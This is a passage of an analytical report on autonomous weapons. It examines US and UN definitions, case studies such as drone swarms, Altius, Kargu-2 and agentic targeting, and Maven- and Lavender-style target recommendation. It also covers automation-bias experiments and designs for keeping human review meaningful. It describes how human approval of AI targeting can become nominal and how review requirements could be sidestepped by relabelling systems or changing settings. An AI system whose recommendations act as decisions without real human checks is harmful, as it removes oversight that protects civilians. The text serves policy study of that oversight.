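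Allen showed that both were wrong. The 2012 version of the directive, then in force, did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in that version or the 2023 one. The mistake could have had practical consequences, because the directive exempts some uses in Pelini's field, defence against drones, even from its extra review.

The directive does require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, recounts that the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. Judgement over the use of force is also broader than control of the weapon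 at the moment of firing. The commander who drew the port's sector exercised that judgement hours before the gun fired.

The phrase gets most of its meaning from the requirements around it. Operators need training in what the system can and cannot do. The interface has to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and the procedures for switching functions on and off have to be clear. An inspector can check all of these, but two competent inspectors could disagree about whether they add up to an appropriate level of judgement for the same weapon.

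The directive does not forbid fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it requires approval from senior officials. Tan thinks a natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise their deployment, which may be correct as a description of practice. He also notes that no report shows the US deploying such a weapon, and that the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one.

### The senior review and the missing revision

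An autonomous weapon outside the exempted uses needs approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Formal development begins only after the preliminary design stage, so a team can experiment with a prototype before senior officials review it. Fielding means operational use and does not include tests or exercises.

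At the first approval, the officials examine the design and plans. They verify that the weapon can keep to the commander's limits on time and area, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they look for results. Testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, operators must be trained, lawyers must have completed a full review, and there must be a way to notice later changes in the environment, the data or how the weapon is used. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogramme the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety requirement, but it also means engineers can quickly loosen the weapon's limits.

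Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Officials are supposed to document the decision that a system needs no review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

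By 2022, no organisation in the department had tried to pass the review, which Allen took as strong evidence of its rigour. That could also be because developers kept their weapons just inside the exemptions. His count also stops before the 2023 version took effect.

In 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. No revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one or what it changed. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood 2026), a draft dated 3 November, still gives the 2023 wording as the US definition. That is consistent with either a missed deadline or a finished revision kept internal. In July, Tan argued for a narrow update explaining how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and where planning agents belong. Until a new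 text appears, the 2023 categories are the ones to test.

### The ICRC's definition and the three loops

According to Outlook India, the ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The US definition is similar, and Lundgren and Wood treat the two as versions of one "standard view" that Human Rights Watch and many states share. This view is broad enough to include missiles that home in on radars, missile interceptors and even landmines, although the US directive excludes mines from its scope.

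The Pentagon uses the definition to decide which weapons need senior approval, while the ICRC uses it to identify weapons it wants states to ban or restrict. A broad definition means some paperwork and a list of exemptions for the Pentagon. In a treaty, an equally broad definition would put air defences that dozens of armed forces already own under negotiation, which gives their owners a reason to argue for a narrower one.

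Outside official texts, people usually speak of humans in, on or out of the loop. Outlook India points out that these are not universally agreed legal classes. Just Security loosely matches the first two to the US categories, and the third follows from them.

| US category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Nearest loop phrase | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
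| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group | Varies with the weapon; a homing missile may allow nothing after launch | In the loop | Not needed |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon | Stop an engagement | On the loop | Needed, apart from certain defensive and non-lethal uses |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing that the definition requires | Out of the loop | Needed, apart from certain non-lethal uses |

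The match is loose because the phrases don't specify which decision the person takes part in. A crew that fires a homing missile at a ship is in the loop when it chooses the target but out of it for the missile's last few kilometres. "On the loop" is even vaguer because it covers both an operator with two seconds to react and one with ten minutes. The US definition is a little better here because it requires that the operator be able to stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

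### What states agreed in September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) had the task of drafting elements for a possible international instrument. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target.

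On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, announced that the 128 states had reached consensus. The text was not yet public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The wording was disputed until nearly the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists suggestions from the chair, dated 31 August, on the paragraph containing the definition, and a revised draft report dated 3 September.

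As Lundgren and Wood quote the final report, the agreed definition has these elements:

- The system is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target.
- It can do so "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do so without intervention by a human being who operates the system.

The second element is the main difference from the US definition. Drafts from 2025 explained "lethal" as able to cause death and added that a weapon still counted if its users aimed it at objects, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin on the talks from the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will. Lundgren and Wood think the agreed wording is still far too broad, because many weapons meant only for equipment can kill people, for example when debris falls on a town. The port's gun would count for that reason. Yet the element excludes weapons that can injure people or wreck property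 but cannot kill, which the ICRC would include.

States did not all read the text the same way. A UN transcript from September records Türkiye joining the consensus with several reservations. Türkiye regards the definition as descriptive and open to later change. In its view, the references to human control and judgement add no legal standard to existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also holds that one paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission limits that a human has authorised beforehand. On that reading, the port commander's table of limits could fulfil the human role.

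The group had earlier replaced the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners had used for years, with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). The newer phrase is easier to accept for states that want human decisions made in advance to count. But it has the same weakness as "appropriate levels" in the US directive, because someone has to decide what the context demands.

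### The Review Conference of November 2026

With a definition agreed, states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference to decide what to do with it. The talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November and ended with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a binding protocol is one option. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

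Reports disagree about whether the result opened formal negotiations. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says it did. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that states failed to agree on launching formal negotiations for a treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Khaama Press' account fits the mandate better, because diplomats now have a text to write and a deadline, but no agreement that the text will be binding.

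About 100 countries had asked for binding rules soon, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and under the consensus rule a single objector can block them. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report.

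The positions of other large military powers are harder to classify. China supports negotiations under the CCW, and its defence ministry stated in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control. Hepworth and colleagues write that China also backed a ban in 2018, but with criteria so implausible that hardly any weapon would have met them. Outlook India reports that India opposes a blanket ban and wants rules on how states use the weapons and with what effects.

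Supporters of a treaty cite several counts of states, which measure different commitments. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that had said they were ready to negotiate based on the expert group's text. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution with a vaguer call to negotiate an instrument. Neither level of support is enough to overcome a veto in Geneva.

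InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for a process outside the CCW. States took that route in 1997 to agree a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the CCW talks in Geneva are likely to produce, but without some of the states that have the most advanced weapons.

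### A tank formation that scatters

All these definitions depend on being able to tell whether a person or a weapon selected the target. Tan describes a case in which this is unclear. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. At launch the target is a particular formation, which is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have broken formation and looked for cover, which leaves open whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

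The answer should depend on how each tank is linked to the operator's original selection. If a surveillance aircraft has followed every tank without a break, the drones are still attacking the same tanks the operator selected, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. This holds even if the tanks scatter, because the directive lets the weapon divide selected targets among its drones and time each attack.

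If nobody has tracked the tanks, the drones can search only by model. Twenty minutes after the last sighting, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be up to 10 kilometres away, so the drones must search a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which keeps growing while they fly. If that circle contains the ten tanks the operator selected and five others of the same model, a drone that attacks the first match it finds has roughly a one in three chance of hitting a tank that no operator selected. It is searching for a type of target, which the directive expressly excludes from the meaning of a specific target group. The swarm has therefore become an autonomous weapon during the flight, even though its software and orders have not changed since launch.

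A swarm that has lost track but arrives soon after the last sighting falls between these two cases. After five minutes the circle covers only about 20 square kilometres, and reconnaissance may give good reason to believe that no other tanks are in it. This resembles the homing missile, where procedures make it likely that only selected targets are in view. The directive gives no figure for how likely this must be. A commander could set one as an action limit, for example by letting a selection expire after five minutes without a track. The directive's requirement that a weapon stop or ask when it cannot keep to the commander's intentions supports such a rule.

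Tan adds that if the swarm then attacks a tank unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. Most enemy tanks are lawful targets whichever formation they belong to, so losing the link to the commander's selection does not by itself make the strike illegal. The danger is that circumstances may change without the commander seeing it. A crew may have surrendered, or a tank may have stopped beside a clinic. Under the ICRC's approach, which starts from what the user does not know, this swarm seems autonomous from the moment the track is lost.

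### A drone that could act alone but waits for approval

The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate attacks as a swarm when linked to the company's Lattice software. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. Tan concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one.

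The definitions then classify the same aircraft differently. The Altius looks autonomous under the directive's phrase "can select and engage", but semi-autonomous under the phrase "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The agreed UN wording is based on what a system is capable of, so it would probably cover the Altius even if an operator approved every strike.

The directive resolves its own conflict by basing the review requirement on a system's modes of operation. It requires senior review for a system with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, but not for one intended only for semi-autonomous use. Whether the Altius needs review therefore depends on whether the version in service has a mode without the approval step. A marketing phrase and a 2023 interview are not enough to establish that, particularly since the product's software can change.

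An earlier dispute over the Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish whether a weapon acted autonomously. STM, the Turkish company that makes the drone, states that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. STM disputes this. The two sides agree on what the drone is but disagree about how it was set up when it was used.

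### An agent that assigns targets to other weapons

In the third case, the software that chooses the target is outside the weapon. Scale AI, a US company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI agents planning, testing and executing actions in several steps. Tan finds it unclear which of the Pentagon's categories such an agent would fall into.

Suppose an agent reads the intelligence feeds, picks a fuel depot and sends its coordinates to a missile battery, which fires without anyone reviewing the choice. The agent carries no warhead, and the directive applies only to weapon systems. The missile flies to the coordinates it received, as a semi-autonomous weapon should. Each maker could truthfully say that its product does not both select and engage targets by itself.

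The directive still covers this arrangement, but only through its rules on the missile. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that an operator has selected, and the glossary defines an operator as a person. If only the agent selected the depot, the missile is being used outside its category, and a combatant commander who allows this is breaking the duty to use weapons in line with their approval. This rightly makes the commander responsible, but only at the point of use, and the senior officials who review autonomous weapons may never have examined the agent.

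A wider definition of "weapon system" would include the agent from the start. Lundgren and Wood quote NATO's definition, which includes the related equipment and services that a weapon needs for "self-sufficiency". Under that definition, an agent would be part of the system if the battery could not work without it, but not if the battery could equally well take its orders from an officer at a keyboard. The phrase "functionally integrated combination" in the December 2025 Geneva draft was better, since it plausibly covers an agent wired to a launcher. That argument weakens as an army connects its agents and weapons more loosely.

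If an officer approves each task, the officer has selected the target and the arrangement is semi-autonomous, at least on paper.

### Whether autonomy belongs to the device or to its use

These cases suggest that no device is autonomous in itself, and that "autonomous" describes what people authorise a weapon to do. Tan makes a more moderate claim, that autonomy depends on both the weapon's capacity and the choice to let it act alone.

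1. To call a weapon autonomous is to describe how the work is divided: the weapon, and not its operator, selects and engages the target.
2. The same device can work under more than one division. A Harpy has an autonomous mode, and a homing missile may or may not choose its own ship.
3. Orders, settings and procedures determine which division applies in a given operation, and people with authority decide on them.
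4. If a device is autonomous under one set of orders and not under another, then autonomy is not a property of the device alone.
5. So autonomy belongs to an authorised use.

The second step is secure, and the third is nearly so, although a fault or an enemy can also change what a weapon does. The first is the most open to challenge. The word "can" appears in the US definition and the 2025 UN draft. Lundgren and Wood keep it in their proposal, which covers machine-based weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. On that view, a weapon locked in its approval mode is still an autonomous weapon, even though it is not acting autonomously.

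Hepworth and colleagues give the argument some support from military practice by proposing "meaningful human command" in place of control. Under mission command, which many Western armies say they follow, a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. A machine's freedom to act would then be delegated, like a junior officer's, and the person delegating it would set the limits. The comparison is weakest on the qualities mission command most depends on, mutual trust and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles.

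The most serious objection is that changing a setting can change what a system is authorised to do. Lundgren and Wood give the example of missile-armed drones that take off on a reconnaissance mission and find enemy positions. Their human overseers then order them to switch to reconnaissance and strike. If the purpose of the mission determined the category, the drones would have become autonomous weapons in mid-air. A state could buy ten thousand drones able to act alone, register them as semi-autonomous because its current orders require approval, and skip the senior review. In a war, it could then change the orders in an afternoon. A treaty that covered only authorised uses would give inspectors little to check, since the drones look the same before and after the change.

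A rule based on capability alone would be too broad. Many drones already carry a camera, recognition software and a warhead. If the rule covered every weapon that a modest software change could make autonomous, it would include a large part of modern arsenals, even weapons whose users approve every strike.

Reviewers and testers should judge a weapon by its capability and examine the most autonomous mode its holders can turn on, because the holders may use that mode in a crisis. Investigators of a particular strike should go by authorised use, because they need to know who permitted what. The directive already does some of this. It requires review of weapons with both kinds of mode, and it forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. But that prohibition is an instruction to people, and the directive does not require a software lock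 to enforce it.

The semi-autonomous label is more credible when the human approval step is harder to remove. If an operator can turn that step off from the same screen used to fly the drone, the weapon should go through senior review as an autonomous one. If turning it off requires new software that a separate office must test and sign, and that office can refuse, the label is much more credible.

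## When a recommendation works as a decision

Locking the approval step keeps a person in the process but does not guarantee that the person decides anything. An officer may work through a long list of targets, spending a few seconds on each, and US policy would still class the weapons then used as semi-autonomous. If the officer had neither the time nor the information to reject any of the targets, the software in practice selected them. The public dispute over this centres on the Pentagon's Maven and two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel.

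### How Maven turns data into a ranked list

The Maven Smart System draws on feeds that different parts of the armed forces built separately. In 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Data that matter for targeting include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Fusing these feeds means working out which data concern the same object, because a radar contact, a radio signal and a vehicle on video may all come from one lorry or from three.

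When an analyst confirms one of the yellow boxes that recognition models draw on the screen, the detection can become a nomination, which is a proposal to attack a particular object. The user can then proceed to a strike order in the same system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

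Language models work in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Analysts can use it to ask questions about documents they upload, or to build assistants with access to their organisation's data and tools. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, said the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Those tasks are much closer to a commander's judgement than identifying a lorry in an image. An unnamed official at the agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from recognition models.

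CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions with no loss of rigour or judgement. Its most striking evidence is how the 20-person targeting cell performed in army exercises, but that performance doesn't indicate error rates. Even so, the deputy secretary of defense wrote in March 2026 that Maven would become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. NATO bought its own version in 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations.

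### Maven in the war with Iran

The US air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

The role of language models is less certain. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays newspaper reports that Maven included Anthropic's model Claude, even as the government was breaking with the company over limits on military use. The reports say the system as a whole suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, but they do not establish that the language model itself proposed any. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also treats Claude's involvement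 as reported but unconfirmed.

The largest claim for AI's role comes from Palantir, which sells the platform. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg TV that people would look back on Iran as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

Central Command counted more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April, 1,000 of them on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The average over the following 40 days was about 300 a day. These figures don't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Staff may have prepared and checked many of the first day's targets months earlier, but they may have had only minutes to review a mobile launcher that a drone found that morning.

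On the first day, a strike also hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation has found the United States responsible. Anyone assessing advisory software would also need to know whether software nominated the school, whether staff took it from an older list, and what the approving officer saw on the screen, none of which that finding establishes.

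### Lavender and Gospel

Maven's recognition models detect objects, and Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. *AI at War*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says Lavender analyses behaviour, social networks and other data to assign each person a level of suspicion.

The best-known claims about Lavender come from a 2024 investigation by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on anonymous intelligence officers. CIGI summarises the main ones. In the early weeks of the war in Gaza, the system identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and marked their homes as potential targets. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, although the system had a reported error rate of 10 per cent. If all three figures held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and one officer could have reviewed it all in 26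 eight-hour shifts. The investigation's sources said they used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man, which would not protect a male civilian.

The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, states the Israeli principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. It also lists automation bias among the challenges.

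Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also doubt the early reporting. Based on a later Washington Post investigation, they think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the military described its rules and the anonymous officers described their practice. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a commander made a real decision about the threshold for the whole list, but not about any particular man on it. Timestamped approval logs would settle much of this, but none are public.

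### How an approval can fail to be a decision

Reviewing nominations improves their accuracy only if reviewers are less likely to approve a wrong nomination than a correct one. If they approve 98 per cent of both, their review is no more selective than a program that rejects 2 per cent at random.

Lack of time is the most obvious reason a recommendation works as a decision. Under US doctrine, staff check a target against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and an estimate of the harm nearby before it is approved, and nobody does that properly in 20 seconds. Sometimes the enemy sets the pace, as when a missile launcher is about to drive into a tunnel. But when the pressure comes from a long queue of fixed buildings nominated by software, a commander could let the queue wait.

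Even a reviewer with plenty of time may have nothing to check the software's label against. To disagree with it, a person needs something the software did not supply, such as raw video, a source who knows the street, or a call to another headquarters. Putting everything on one screen may remove one check. The staff who used to carry detections between eight or nine systems wasted a great deal of effort, but they may have noticed when two systems gave conflicting information.

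Language models add to the problem because they write fluently. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. When analysts pass these on, colleagues may see the same error again in what appears to be someone else's work.

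The third weakness is that the list of options may be incomplete. An officer may study three ways to destroy a fuel depot and choose the one with the smallest blast. The officer has made a real choice, but the list may not include waiting until the night shift has gone home, or leaving the depot alone because the army will need it next month. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that governments should therefore study how these systems shape what commanders see and how quickly they act.

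Carnegie Endowment (2026) separates all this from another effect, which is that forces can generate and attack lawful targets faster and in greater numbers. Better review would not remove that effect. The legal test of proportionality applies to each attack separately, so an officer can judge each of 300 strikes correctly without anyone having judged whether a city can bear all 300.

### The case for the software

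Staffs without such software also make mistakes, and a fair comparison has to count them. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement. A rule of distrusting the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

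Software can also show reviewers footage they would otherwise never see, including footage that could help protect civilians, such as video of children entering a building every morning. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody watched the footage. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before the project people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

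*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the optimistic case that handing routine work to software leaves people more time for legal and strategic judgement. It also describes over-reliance as the chief danger.

This is a good argument for the software, but commanders decide how to use the saved time. If a targeting cell that needed an hour per target now needs six minutes, it can spend the other 54 minutes examining each target or process ten times as many. Officials and suppliers publicise targets per day, which suggests that much of the time went into processing more targets. RUSI warns that forces may give up human consideration for speed as these tools become normal.

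### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested how people respond to a machine's advice in military tasks. They look for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

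People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those moderately familiar, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much and that more knowledge corrects this.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it measures reliance on advice, counting changes towards right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

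Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. Using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer, they found that cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds if it had been and 4.6 per cent if it had not.

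Training may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the cadets chose to take part, were much better at the task to begin with, and answered three years after the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than bias. That figure is probably inflated. Their analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets. With 236 people playing five easier rounds each, and AI advice given in four in nine of those rounds, there would be about 524 rounds with advice. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include some in which the advice matched the cadet's own answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse.

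In an Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and gave them a mouse to aim and fire a remote weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some clips carried labels like those of recognition software, either right or wrong, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly. What the stranger was holding mattered much more, and in one series cadets were considerably more likely to choose wrongly when it was a camera than when it was a rifle.

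The cadets may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. But the cadets could see the stranger for themselves, which suggests that independent information protects people against a bad label. An officer who sees only a name and a suspicion score doesn't have that information.

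The test closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a detailed replica of a targeting system the military uses. Across two experiments, participants showed aversion to the algorithm, not automation bias, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendation reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprinted the abstract, wondered whether participants behaved differently because they were being watched. That is a fair concern, but a bigger one is that survey participants have not spent a night shift reviewing some two hundred nominated targets before they decide.

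The aircraft experiments also differ from Maven in that participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven analyst sees the yellow box first. People tend to defend an answer they have already given, so the low switching rates may understate how much a label sways someone who has not yet formed a view. The experiments could not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alert.

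Work on language models is at an earlier stage. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study which found that they can improve accuracy in security decisions but can also cause over-reliance and less independent thinking. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly gave some of 30 participants an AI tool for analysing 50 media articles. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that instructors at the US Army's staff college compared a staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents. Both trials set out to measure what the tool adds to the work. They did not set out to test whether people notice when a language model has nominated the wrong building as a target, which is a more urgent question now that such models reportedly run inside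 Maven.

### The arithmetic of review

Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes between them. If the software sends them 1,000 nominations, they can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each one. If 10 per cent of the nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, they let 50 wrong nominations through.

The number of wrong nominations that pass is the number of nominations, times the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. The table varies these inputs, using assumed values to show how they interact.

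| Case | Nominations | Minutes for each | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers | 1,000 | 4.8 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Twice the nominations, equally careful review | 2,000 | 2.4 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Twice the nominations, hurried review | 2,000 | 2.4 | 200 | 25% | 150 |
| Software with half the error rate, reviewers who trust it more | 1,000 | 4.8 | 50 | 20% | 40 |
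| Sixty-three reviewers | 1,000 | 30 | 100 | 80% | 20 |

Doubling the volume more than doubles the harm if haste also makes reviewers worse. In the fourth case, halving the software's errors reduces the mistakes that pass only from 50 to 40, because the reviewers relax. There is some evidence for this effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

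A sensible headquarters would vary the time it spends on each nomination instead of giving every one 4.8 minutes. If it spends two minutes on each of 900 routine targets, such as known radar sites, it has half an hour for each of the remaining 100. This is probably the best use of a small staff, but it works only if most of the errors are among those 100. The headquarters also has to sort the nominations first, and if it leaves that to the nominating software, an error the software makes with high confidence will get only two minutes of review.

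Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. The same ten people must do twice as many reviews, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each, and two people looking at the same misleading picture will tend to miss the same things. The number of wrong nominations that pass would fall from 50 to 25 only if the second reviewer caught half of what the first missed.

### Keeping advice advisory

The most basic protection is to prevent the system from carrying out its own recommendations. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, a Brazilian proposal for AI agents in command and control, lets agents suggest and rank countermeasures but requires a person to approve any recommendation that would affect a weapon. The design has no prototype yet. For software like Maven, the equivalent would be to deny the recommending program any credentials for sending an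 order, so that an officer has to issue it. The delay of some seconds is a serious objection when the target is an incoming missile, but a weak one when it is a warehouse.

A gate helps only if the reviewer can tell what a recommendation is based on, so the Brazilian design requires a justification that the reviewer can trace to the data behind it. Showing the data itself, with its age and origin, is more useful than a paragraph of explanation. For example, the software could list a video from 06:10 and an intercept from Tuesday, and warn the reviewer if both reports derive from one source. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations improved evaluation, but Kahn and colleagues caution that simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. Designers could also ask reviewers for their own identification before revealing the software's, as in the aircraft experiments.

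Refusing should take no more effort than approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification to a colonel, a tired captain will approve. The screen should offer "not enough information" as a full answer, and a nomination that nobody has approved by the deadline should lapse. The commander's habits matter as much as the screen, because a reviewer whose refusals keep drawing complaints about the daily total of approvals will soon refuse less.

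The system should record every approval and refusal, along with the name of the person who made it, the time they took and the material on their screen. The Brazilian proposal would log every command and measure how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its recommendations. Approval times are easy to interpret at the extremes, since a median of eight seconds means that nobody is checking the recommendations.

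Override rates are harder to interpret, because the same rate can reflect good or poor review. Reviewers will refuse 5 per cent of nominations if 10 per cent are wrong and they catch half, or if 5 per cent are wrong and they catch them all. Airports test their screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners find. A headquarters could likewise plant nominations it knows to be wrong, preferably in exercises, because a live queue would need a very reliable safeguard to prevent an attack on a planted target.

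## Automated air defence

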